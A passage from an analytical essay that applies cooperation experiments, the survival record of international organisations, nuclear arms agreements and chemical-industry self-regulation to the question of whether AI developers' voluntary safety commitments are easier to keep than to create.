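| One round | 23.8 | 32.6 |
| 27 rounds, changing groups | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| 27 rounds, fixed groups, with punishment | 43.1 | 44.1 |

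In the single round, the pool was 27% smaller under maintenance than under provision. Almost a quarter of the maintenance groups ended with less than a tenth of the tokens they could have had, and no provision group did that badly. In changing groups, the gap appeared at the start, but cooperation then fell to about 5% of the maximum in both versions. In fixed groups, the gap lasted. Staying with the same people doubled the average pool under provision, from 8.2 to 16.9 tokens, but added only 3.6 tokens under maintenance, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

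Cooperation also declined in the fixed provision groups. Their pool held 41.3 tokens in the first round but averaged 16.9 over all 27 rounds. From the second round on, these groups had cooperation of their own to preserve, and without punishment they mostly failed to do so.

### Why restraint earns less in return

Before the main game, every student used a table to state how much they would contribute or withdraw for each average amount the others might choose. Any student's table might determine real payments, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. By this measure, 64% of students in the provision version were conditional cooperators, compared with 42% in the maintenance version. Free riders, who took or kept everything regardless of what others did, made up 17% under provision and 28% under maintenance. In a supplement to the paper, Gächter and colleagues sorted the same answers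 with a statistical method that doesn't fix the categories in advance, and again found fewer conditional cooperators under maintenance.

Their explanation is that because leaving the pool alone requires no action, people see it as less generous than contributing, even when it costs the same and helps others just as much. People therefore feel less need to reciprocate it.

Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and Perceptions in Provision and Maintenance Public Goods*, asked 185 students and 401 American online workers to rate other people's choices from −100 (very unkind) to +100 (very kind). Both samples rated contributing half or all of one's tokens to a shared pool as kinder than leaving the same number in the pool. They also rated contributing nothing as more unkind than withdrawing everything.

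Some people may also have misunderstood the game. In a further experiment with 696 students, 13% of those in the provision version wrongly believed that they would earn the most by contributing more when others did. Only 5% made the equivalent mistake in the maintenance version. A selfish person with this belief would look like a conditional cooperator. When the researchers excluded people who made mistakes, the gap in conditional cooperators fell from 17 percentage points to between 10 and 15, depending on which mistakes they counted. Confusion seems to explain part of the gap but not most of it.

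*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) gives more reason for doubt. Participants were asked which choice was best for themselves and which was best for the group. Those in the maintenance version were more likely than those in the provision version to know what was best for themselves (62% against 44%), but less likely to know what was best for the group (60% against 75%). When the researchers controlled for the two answers separately, the version people played no longer had a significant effect on cooperation. The gap in cooperation isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because an existing pool may lead people to notice what they could take from it. In that case, the difference in understanding is one way the two versions produce different behaviour.

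### How well the gap replicates

The gap has replicated, but it is probably smaller than the original figures suggest. Several earlier studies of similar games found no difference, and one found more cooperation when people had to refrain from taking. To see why, Gächter and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments by drawing repeatedly on the attitudes and beliefs they had measured, with 60 people per version, as is typical of the field. Cooperation was lower under maintenance in 70% of the simulations, and about 9% lower on average. A single experiment of that size would therefore have a fairly good chance of missing the effect or finding the reverse.

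In the 2022 paper, 703 American online workers played the same one-round game. They contributed 52% of their tokens under provision but left only 39% in the pool under maintenance. Conditional cooperators were more common than among the British students, but their share was still higher under provision (80%) than under maintenance (67%). When Gächter and colleagues invited some of the students back after four months, about six in ten fell into the same category as before. That is more than chance would produce, but many people's attitudes had changed.

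With 3,653 British participants, Isler and colleagues found a gap of 4.6 percentage points when people had no time limit. To test whether the gap comes from quick reactions or careful thought, they also made some people decide quickly and others wait. In one study, people had to answer either within 10 seconds or after 10 seconds, and the gap was about 7 points in both cases. In another, the fast group had only 5 seconds, and the gap was 7.2 points in that group and 1.3 points among people who had to wait, mainly because those who waited took less from the existing pool.

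The second result is relevant to applying these experiments to companies, which usually take much longer than 10 seconds to change a policy. However, it only just reached statistical significance, and the other study didn't find it. Gächter was an author of all three papers, so the replications are not fully independent of the original. The 2022 paper cites two other teams with consistent findings on attitudes, one of which studied more than 2,000 people in Denmark.

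### What punishment changed

In the punishment experiment, each member of a fixed group could pay 1 unit to reduce another member's earnings by 3, up to five times per person in each round. Four such payments cancel the 12 units that someone gains by taking everything, and three other members can easily make four between them. The average pool rose to 43.1 tokens under maintenance and 44.1 under provision, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

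People punished low cooperation more heavily when maintaining a shared good than when creating one, and those punished increased their cooperation by more. Gächter and colleagues had expected less punishment under maintenance, because people rewarded cooperation less there. The researchers suggest that maintaining an existing good requires stronger outside incentives because people feel less obliged to return one another's restraint.

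Punishment had a much larger effect than the starting point. In fixed groups without punishment, provision had an advantage of about 6 tokens over maintenance. Allowing punishment added more than 32 tokens under maintenance and 27 under provision. If the same is true of AI commitments, whether anyone can penalise a company for breaking a commitment matters more than whether the commitment is old or new.

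Keohane doubted that selfish governments would pay to punish a cheater, but many students did pay, and the free riders among them reacted to low cooperation about as strongly as the conditional cooperators did. But each payment for punishment costs the group 4 units, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. Each extra token in the pool is worth 0.6 units more to the group than if someone had kept it, so 32.5 extra tokens gain the group 19.5 units a round. Five payments a round would wipe out that gain. Punishment therefore benefits the group only if people soon cooperate well enough that they rarely need it.

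### Groups that keep what they could not have started

A different line of experiments gives existing cooperation a clear advantage. They use a game in which everyone's result depends on whoever makes the least effort, as on an assembly line that can go no faster than its slowest worker. In the version that Weber (2006) used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each player chooses a number from 1 to 7 and earns, in dollars:

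0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (own number)

Everyone earns $0.90 if all choose 7 and $0.30 if all choose 1. A player who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Nobody can gain by choosing a lower number than everyone else, so the only reason to choose a low number is fear that someone else will, which makes this an assurance problem.

Pairs usually reach 7, but large groups almost never do. Weber started five groups with all twelve players, and in all five the lowest choice fell to 1. He then started nine groups with two players each and added the others slowly, nearly always one at a time. Newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. After reaching twelve members, five of these nine groups still had a lowest choice of at least 3 for two or more rounds, and three of the five were at 7.

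A large group could therefore keep a high standard that no group of that size had established from scratch. This is hysteresis of the kind Keohane described, although four of the nine groups lost most of what they had built. For the standard to last, newcomers also had to know the group's history. Weber grew three more groups whose newcomers hadn't seen the earlier results, and in all three the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

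In one group, the lowest choice had fallen by 1 when new members joined, and several players began to expect this and lowered their numbers in advance. Apparently, a group can set a precedent for lowering its standard as well as for keeping it. If AI developers come to expect every new version of a rival's safety policy to be looser than the last, they may start to loosen their own policies first.

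Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied groups that had already failed to coordinate. Four "employees" of an imaginary firm each chose how hard to work, and all received a bonus that depended on the lowest effort in the group. The bonus was low at first, and most groups sank to the minimum effort. When the experimenters raised the bonus, coordination improved. When they later cut it, the groups that had improved mostly kept working hard, even though incentives that weak had not produced high effort at the start.

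These groups recovered more easily than Keohane's argument suggests, since small increases in the bonus worked as well as large ones. Brandts and Cooper also report this in the version they published in 2006. They think the increase worked mainly as a signal, since everyone saw it at once and could guess that the others would respond. Restarting the game without changing the bonus didn't help. A new joint pledge that changes nobody's incentives may be more like a restart than a bonus increase, unless the companies that sign it have another reason to expect one another to behave differently.

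Large groups may also be easier to create when people can choose whom to join. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players of a similar game could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups could earn more. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated well. These groups grew from small ones whose members already put in high effort and trusted one another enough not to panic when someone's effort dipped. A few AI developers that trust one another might start an agreement and let others join later.

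### What the two kinds of experiment test

Gächter and colleagues made the incentives in their two versions identical, which let them test cleanly for status quo bias but also removed Keohane's main reasons for expecting old agreements to last. Nobody paid to found either kind of group, and members of a maintenance group knew no more about one another than members of a provision group did. The result shows that people don't automatically feel loyal to a good because it already exists, but it doesn't refute Keohane, who never relied on such loyalty.

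The experimenters also supplied the existing pool. Nobody in the group had shown any restraint before the first round, so the group started with a shared good but no record of cooperation. Weber's larger groups had inherited such a record. This may be the most useful difference between the two sets of experiments, because an AI commitment can resemble either. Several companies that have complied with a promise for years, and have seen one another do so, have something like the history in Weber's groups. A promise that nobody has yet had to act on, such as Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, is more like the untouched pool.

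In the pool game, "maintenance" means only not taking from the pool, and "provision" means giving to it. Either can be part of an old promise or a new one. An AI company can make a new promise not to train a certain kind of model, which requires restraint, or keep an old promise to publish its test results, which requires it to provide something. The experiments may therefore be better evidence about the effects of a promise's content than of its age. Rivals can see that a developer is being generous when it publishes its safety research or lets in outside evaluators, but if it quietly holds back a model, they may assume that the model wasn't ready. Announcing the delay and explaining what the developer gave up might prompt more cooperation in return, though none of these experiments tested that.

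### From students to firms

Students in these experiments played for small amounts, about £20 each in the Nottingham laboratory. AI companies may lose billions by waiting, so their temptation not to cooperate could be much larger relative to what they gain from cooperating. Companies may also care less than students about returning a kindness, so the free riders in the pool game are perhaps a better guide to their behavior. Even the free riders responded more to other people's cooperation in fixed groups than in changing ones, presumably because they expected to benefit. Leading AI developers have a similar reason to reciprocate because they meet the same rivals repeatedly.

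Weber's game, where a good record can sustain itself, is the more relevant experiment if developers face an assurance problem. If they face a prisoner's dilemma, the game with the pool is more relevant, and cooperation in both versions of that game declined until people could punish one another.

Developers also know less than the players did. After every round, Weber's players learned the lowest choice, and the Nottingham students learned how their group had done. A company that joins an AI agreement late may know only what the existing members have published about themselves. It would then resemble the newcomers in the three groups that failed more than the newcomers who had watched every round.

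## How long international institutions and arms agreements have lasted

The players in those experiments dealt with one another for an hour or two. International organisations date back to 1815, so their record is a much longer test of Keohane's expectation that regimes evolve rather than die. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that 218 of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015.

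She counted only organisations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. She left out bodies that other international organisations had set up. She also recorded how each dead organisation ended. States replaced 61 with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other organisations. Another 48 became inactive, and she counted them as dead after ten years without activity. Only four expired on a date set in their founding treaties.

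Many international organisations ended early. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and 22% ended within a decade of their founding. But organisations don't seem to end just because they are old, since 11 of the 24 founded before 1900 were still operating in 2015.

### Which organisations survive

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used proportional hazards analysis to look for features that protect an organisation. The hazard is the risk that an organisation ends at a given age, if it has lasted that long. The method estimates how much each feature multiplies this risk, with the other features held constant.

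By 2015, 28% of the global organisations had ended, compared with 41% of the regional ones. The gap appears far larger in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's model, where European organisations were about seven times as likely to end as global ones. But the model also adjusts for whether membership was open to every state, as it was in 94 of the 110 global organisations. The effects of two features that overlap this much are hard to separate, so the plain percentages are a safer guide. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that global organisations survive because they can spread their risks. An economic crisis in one region may end a regional trade body, while a global one is still useful to its members elsewhere.

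She also concludes that broad mandates help, because an organisation with many tasks can shift its effort when one becomes obsolete. The evidence for this is weaker. General-purpose organisations had a lower risk of death than economic ones, but the difference was only weakly significant, and her separate measure of scope shows no advantage for broad organisations. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, found some support for her conclusion in a sample of 150 organisations, where the risk of death rose with age for those with a single task.

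Doing technical work makes a clearer difference to whether an organisation survives. Of the 47 organisations in existence when the First World War began, 16 had ended by 1929. These included only two of the 19 technical organisations, but six of the ten economic ones and both of the security ones. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived both world wars, and governments that had fought each other still needed to exchange mail afterwards.

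Over the two centuries, security bodies were the least likely to survive. If an organisation with a successor counts as surviving, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's estimates imply that, compared with an economic body, a security body had about 1.8 times the risk of death and a technical body about half. She thinks security bodies did worse because a war or a shift in power can remove their whole purpose, as happened to the Warsaw Pact in 1991. In a follow-up article, *What kills international organisations?* (2020), she found that outside shocks were a leading immediate cause of death. The organisations most likely to succumb were new, had few members or lacked a central structure.

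A commitment among AI developers could resemble either kind of body. A shared format for reporting test results requires little of each company and becomes more useful as others adopt it. A promise to delay a powerful model affects what the companies compete over, so the record of security bodies is probably the better guide to how long it will last.

Older organisations were also less likely to end. The risk was highest in the first three decades and levelled off at about 50 years. Keohane's argument would explain this if members slowly build up expertise and habits that they would lose by leaving. But the same pattern can appear when no organisation becomes more durable, because the fragile ones tend to end sooner. Suppose half of all new organisations have a 10% chance of ending in any decade and the other half have a 50% chance. In the first decade, 30% of them end. Of those that remain,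 24% end in the second decade, and 19% of the rest end in the third, although each organisation is as fragile as it was at the start. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni was able to compare organisations facing the same shock in the First World War, and the survivors were on average only a year older than those that ended.

### Replacing instead of reforming

Succession was the most common way for an organisation to end, although Keohane expected unhappy members to amend a regime before they abandoned it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted a succession only if the new organisation differed significantly in its members, mandate or functions. She suggests that states may create a new organisation to escape members who can block reform. Consistent with this, Debre and Dijkstra found that replacement was more likely when an organisation's members voted differently in the United Nations General Assembly.

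These successions are evidence against Keohane's claim that states prefer amendment, but weaker evidence against the idea that cooperation itself lasts. When the League of Nations dissolved in 1946, it formally transferred several of its functions to the United Nations. If successions and mergers count as continued cooperation, the share of organisations that died falls from 39% to 21%.

Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, found that 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones. They classed an organisation as major if it had a large membership, strong institutions or a substantial staff. The League of Nations was one of the 21 major organisations that died. Its members thought it had performed so badly that it was worth setting up a new organisation.

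In Debre and Dijkstra's sample of 150 organisations, staff size was the best predictor of whether an organisation died. Those with more than 50 staff had a 77% to 89% lower risk than smaller ones, depending on the period. Officials may keep an organisation alive by finding compromises among its members or new work for it to do. However, exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150, and most of the gaps were in organisations that had died. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small when the available sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so some dead organisations may count as small because they left few records. This would exaggerate the effect. Governments also tend to give more staff to organisations they already value.

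Clauses that let members withdraw from the treaty or amend it had no detectable effect on survival. This is a little surprising, because negotiators include them to help agreements survive changing circumstances. The result is weak evidence that the clauses are useless, since only 36 organisations in the sample died and a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The study also measured whether organisations survived, and the clauses might matter more for whether members follow the rules.

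### When members leave

International organisations have usually survived the exit of a member, so one developer leaving a joint pledge may not end it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals in general did not raise the risk of death. A state usually leaves because its preferences differ from those of the other members, who may find it easier to cooperate once it has gone.

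The exit of a founding member raised the risk that an organisation would die, but organisations tended to survive the exit of an economically powerful member, often because they reformed or the member came back. In an earlier working paper, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reported that 40% of states that left an organisation later rejoined it. Only 12 of the 130 organisational deaths they counted followed a withdrawal.

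The evidence does not show that a powerful member can leave without endangering the organisation. Powerful states may belong to sturdier organisations in the first place, and they may leave only when they expect the other members to keep a place open for them. It is also unclear whether an organisation is more likely to die when several members leave. The working paper found that the risk rose with the share of members that withdrew, but the published article found no strong association. An AI pledge with six signatories, all of them founders, would have much less to sustain it after a withdrawal than an organisation with a hundred members and its own staff.

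### Organisations that exist but do little

An international organisation can survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organisations since 1950 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. An organisation counted as alive if it met at least once a year and made some progress towards its goals. A zombie kept its offices open and met occasionally, but achieved little of what its founders had wanted.

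On these figures, about 90% of the organisations still formally existed, but just over half were working. The boundaries between these categories can be uncertain. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, began as an economic agreement in 1988, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take its turn as president, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray found that organisations stayed active when they could attract capable staff and let them make decisions. Location mattered too, because talented officials prefer some cities to others. As with staff size, the causation could run the other way, since good people prefer to work for organisations that are already effective. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes judging each organisation's meetings and activities against its own past record. Outsiders could test an AI pledge similarly by checking whether its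 signatories still meet and publish as often as they did in its first year.

### The missing attempts

These figures can't show whether agreements are easier to keep than to make, because they cover only organisations that were successfully founded. Suppose governments try to found 100 organisations and succeed with 30, of which 12 later die. The founding rate is 30% and the survival rate is 60%, so keeping an organisation looks easier than making one. If governments instead founded 90 of the 100 and 36 of those died, the survival rate would still be 60%, but making an organisation would look easier than keeping it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's death rate of 39% is consistent with both cases.

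Lists of defunct international organisations don't include those that were proposed but never created. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The plan may be better evidence of how hard it is to create an international organisation than anything on those lists.

The organisations that governments did found are also an unusual group, because they probably offered larger benefits or faced weaker opposition than the ones that never got started. Their survival is therefore weak evidence of how long a rule would last if its members had barely agreed on it. Keohane's claim compares keeping a rule with creating the same rule under the same conditions. Comparing successful organisations with abandoned proposals would confuse the effect of already existing with that of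 being a better idea.

The comparison is also difficult because the two tasks take different amounts of time. Negotiators may succeed or fail within three years, while members have to keep an organisation going for decades. An organisation with a 98% chance of surviving each year has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years, so many organisations can fail over a long period even if keeping one going is fairly easy in any one year.

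A proper test would need a register of attempts to make agreements, as well as of organisations. For each attempt, it would record when governments first made a formal proposal, what the rule would have required, who wanted it and how the talks ended. Treaties that governments signed but never brought into force would be easy to find. Conferences that ended without a text would be harder to find, and proposals that officials dropped in private might be impossible to recover. Researchers could then compare what happened in places where a rule already existed with what happened over the same years in similar places where one was being proposed. They would also need to check whether members complied, because otherwise an organisation that still existed but achieved little would count as a success.

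Case studies can show the order of events and what the parties stood to gain, though they can't replace such a register. The data on organisations doesn't cover the arms agreements below, because they were either bilateral or had no organisation of their own.

| Arrangement | Time to negotiate | Period of restraint | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | No joint text | November 1958 to August 1961 | Their own monitoring |
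| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Almost five years | October 1963 to the present | Their own monitoring |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Two and a half years | October 1972 to June 2002 | Satellites and a joint commission |
| New START | About one year | February 2011 to February 2026 | Satellites, exchanges of data and inspections |

### The test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing if others did. The United States and Britain completed their own tests before stopping. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the meantime, set off two more explosions in early November. All three countries then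 stopped testing for almost 34 months.

Each country had made its own statement suspending nuclear tests, with its own conditions, and could withdraw it. They had never signed a common text. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did.

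In 1958, scientists from both sides had recommended a worldwide network of about 170 monitoring stations, but governments never built it. Each side relied on its own instruments, which could detect a large explosion in the atmosphere but would probably miss a small one underground. The instruments also gave little warning of preparations for a test, which turned out to be the more serious gap. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it set off the first explosion two days later. It tested dozens of weapons that autumn, including the largest bomb ever exploded. One of its justifications was that France, an American ally that had never joined the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960.

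The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to start a new atmospheric series. A side that prepared in secret could therefore gain months on a side that had trusted the moratorium. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. The breakdown had made the same arrangement harder to start again, which is the unfavourable side of hysteresis.

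The moratorium was easier to make than to keep, as Keohane's premises would suggest. Its founders had invested almost nothing in it, and it gave them little information about one another's intentions.

The three governments nevertheless signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, less than two years after the moratorium ended. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both sides, and both had less to gain from more tests because they had recently finished large series of them. The United States still wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations without visiting the other's territory. A party can withdraw on three months' notice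 if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

More than sixty years later the treaty is still in force, and none of the three has openly tested in the places it covers. Negotiating it took almost five years, so keeping it has clearly been easier. That fits Keohane's premise that institutions are harder to create than to maintain, and each side also learned in Geneva what the other would accept and what its own instruments could detect. But the negotiators had also removed the hardest part of the problem by allowing underground tests. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after it signed, nearly all of them underground. In terms of the earlier worked example, the looser rule reduced the temptation to cheat by much more than it reduced the benefit of cooperating. A full ban that was equally hard to negotiate might not have lasted nearly as long.

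### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing defences against long-range missiles. Each worried that it could no longer deter an attack if the other could shoot down most of its missiles. The obvious response was to build more missiles, which would encourage more defences. When the United States first proposed limits in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought it strange to restrict weapons that protected people. Formal talks started in November 1969, and Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting these defences in May 1972.

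The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Neither country could build a defence of its whole territory, or develop or test defences based at sea, in the air or in space. Each side used satellites to check that the other was complying, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A joint commission met regularly to discuss suspected violations.

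At first neither government was much tempted to break the treaty, because missile defence didn't work very well. The United States closed its only permitted site in 1976, within months of completing it. Disputes became more serious in the 1980s, as both governments looked for ways around the treaty's limits without leaving it. American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union denied the violation for several years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. Meanwhile, the Reagan administration wanted to develop defences in space and claimed in 1985 that the treaty allowed more testing than earlier administrations had believed. Many senators objected, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter reading in 1993.

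The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 comes close to a test that would help decide between Keohane and the realists. One of the two parties to the treaty had disappeared, and Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been when it signed. The United States could have left at little risk, but it stayed for another ten years. This looks like the delay that Keohane predicts. A realist could reply that American interests hadn't yet changed in the way that mattered. National missile defence became a widely shared goal in Washington only after North Korea tested a long-range rocket over Japan in August 1998. Measured from that launch, the delay was a little over three years.

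In December 2001, President Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, saying that it prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and construction of a new defensive site in Alaska began that week. Russia's retaliation was mild. On 14 June it declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement on offensive missiles that had never entered into force. Three weeks earlier, Bush and Vladimir Putin had signed another treaty to reduce their countries' nuclear arsenals.

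The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took five years to make after the first American proposal and then lasted thirty, so on the whole keeping it was easier. The premise about information held up best. Satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the treaty's commission let the two governments argue about it without leaving the treaty. Fear of retaliation and damage to reputation did not stop the United States from leaving. It used the treaty's withdrawal clause, so it could say that it had broken no promise. Since 2002 no new treaty has limited missile defences, although Russia has often complained about American ones. Conditions since then have not been good enough to make another treaty, even if those in the 1990s were good enough to keep the old one.

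### New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, after about a year of negotiation. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers in total. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

One year is a short time to negotiate a treaty as detailed as New START. The negotiators could borrow many definitions and procedures from the first START treaty, which had taken most of the 1980s to negotiate and had expired in December 2009. Both countries also had experienced inspectors. Keohane argued that an existing regime makes further agreements easier to reach, and this is a good example. New START's speed is therefore weak evidence of how long two countries would need without that history.

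New START was due to expire in February 2021 but could be extended once, for up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to negotiate a broader treaty that would cover more types of warhead and include China. China refused to take part, and the talks with Russia ended without a deal. President Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and the United States and Russia extended the existing treaty for five years on 3 February, two days before it would have lapsed. The United States could agree to the extension through an exchange of notes, whereas a new treaty would have needed the votes of two thirds of the Senate. This is the clearest case here of an existing agreement being easier to keep than a new one was to make, because the same two countries attempted both within a year. However, Trump and Biden wanted different things, and a broader treaty would have been harder to agree on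 than a new treaty with the old terms.

The treaty's inspections did not last as long as its limits. Both sides stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. By then or soon after, relations were too poor for inspections to resume easily, and in August 2022, six months after its full invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors return. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would stay within the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

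Here the link between issues made it harder for governments to keep their promises, whereas Keohane expected such links to help. A war over something else damaged the system for checking the nuclear limits, even though those limits weren't Russia's main complaint. AI developers would be taking the same risk if they tied a safety agreement to their other business with each other.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no agreement on it. The treaty had already used its only extension, so keeping the limits legally binding would have required a new one. It expired on 5 February 2026. That day Trump rejected an extension and called for experts to work on a new and better treaty. The following week Russia's foreign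 minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

Mutual restraint after February 2026 would therefore rest on much the same basis as the test moratorium of 1958. Each country can use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile, and both could add warheads to missiles they already have. The treaty ended on a date set in its text, so its end does not prove that it had become too hard to keep. The two governments were then left with the harder task of making a new agreement.

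### The present moratoria on nuclear testing

The national moratoria that began in the 1990s have lasted far longer than the 1958 moratorium. Russia has not announced a nuclear test explosion since the Soviet Union's last one in 1990. Britain's last test was in 1991, the United States' was in 1992, and France's and China's were in 1996. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998 and then declared moratoria. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since then, most recently in September 2017.

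A treaty to make this restraint permanent has been much harder to complete. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it can enter into force only after 44 named countries ratify it. Eight of them have not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States Senate voted against ratification in 1999. For thirty years, most nuclear powers have followed a rule they have been unable to make legally binding. This is good evidence for Keohane's claim, though part of the difference is that joining the treaty means giving up the freedom to resume testing at will, which countries keep under a moratorium.

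The moratoria of the 1990s have lasted longer than those of 1958, although they were no more binding. One reason is that the established nuclear powers are less tempted to test, since they have data from earlier tests and can study their weapons with computers and with experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. Another is that governments have much better information about whether others are testing. The treaty isn't in force, but its preparatory organisation already runs more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories around the world.

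The moratoria have recently come under strain. On 30 October 2025 Trump said that he had ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin then asked officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, which China denied. The monitoring organisation said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Its network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so the organisation could not rule out a much smaller test.

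As of February 2026, none of the United States, Russia and China had announced a return to explosive nuclear testing. The United States has carried out about 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more than the United States if everyone resumed. This gives the United States a reason to keep its moratorium even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, unless it comes to believe that others are testing in secret.

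## What sustained voluntary rules in other industries and in science

Companies and scientists have governments above them that can punish a broken promise, which the nuclear powers did not. They also depend on insurers, customers and funders who can make a violation expensive. Voluntary rules among companies and scientists can therefore have supports that a moratorium between states lacks, and how well such rules have worked depends largely on which of these supports they had.

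| | Responsible Care | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Recombinant DNA pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What started it** | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Scientists' own worries, 1973–74 |
| **Who could see violations** | At first, mainly the company itself | Inspectors, many of them from other utilities | Colleagues, later committees and the funder |
| **What a violator lost** | Very little | Standing, cheap insurance, perhaps permission to operate | Reputation, later grants |
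| **How it developed** | Outside certification from 2005 | Still operating in 2026 | Replaced by the funder's guidelines in 1976 |

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Americans were already losing confidence in chemical companies, and polls showed that most did not distinguish one company from another. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified its own version in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The American version's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could decide by how much.

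Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions plants must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry that year.

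The firms that joined tended to pollute more than similar firms that stayed out. In the simpler models, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, this gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because this method could estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left during the period. They also point out that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look worse. The safer conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement.

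The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. But King and Lenox estimate that after 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. This may be because the programme shifted public attention to the companies outside it.

Later research on the same early period found more mixed results for the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that from 1988 to 2001 members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members,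 put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is quite uncertain. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because accidents, unlike a slow decline in emissions, make the news.

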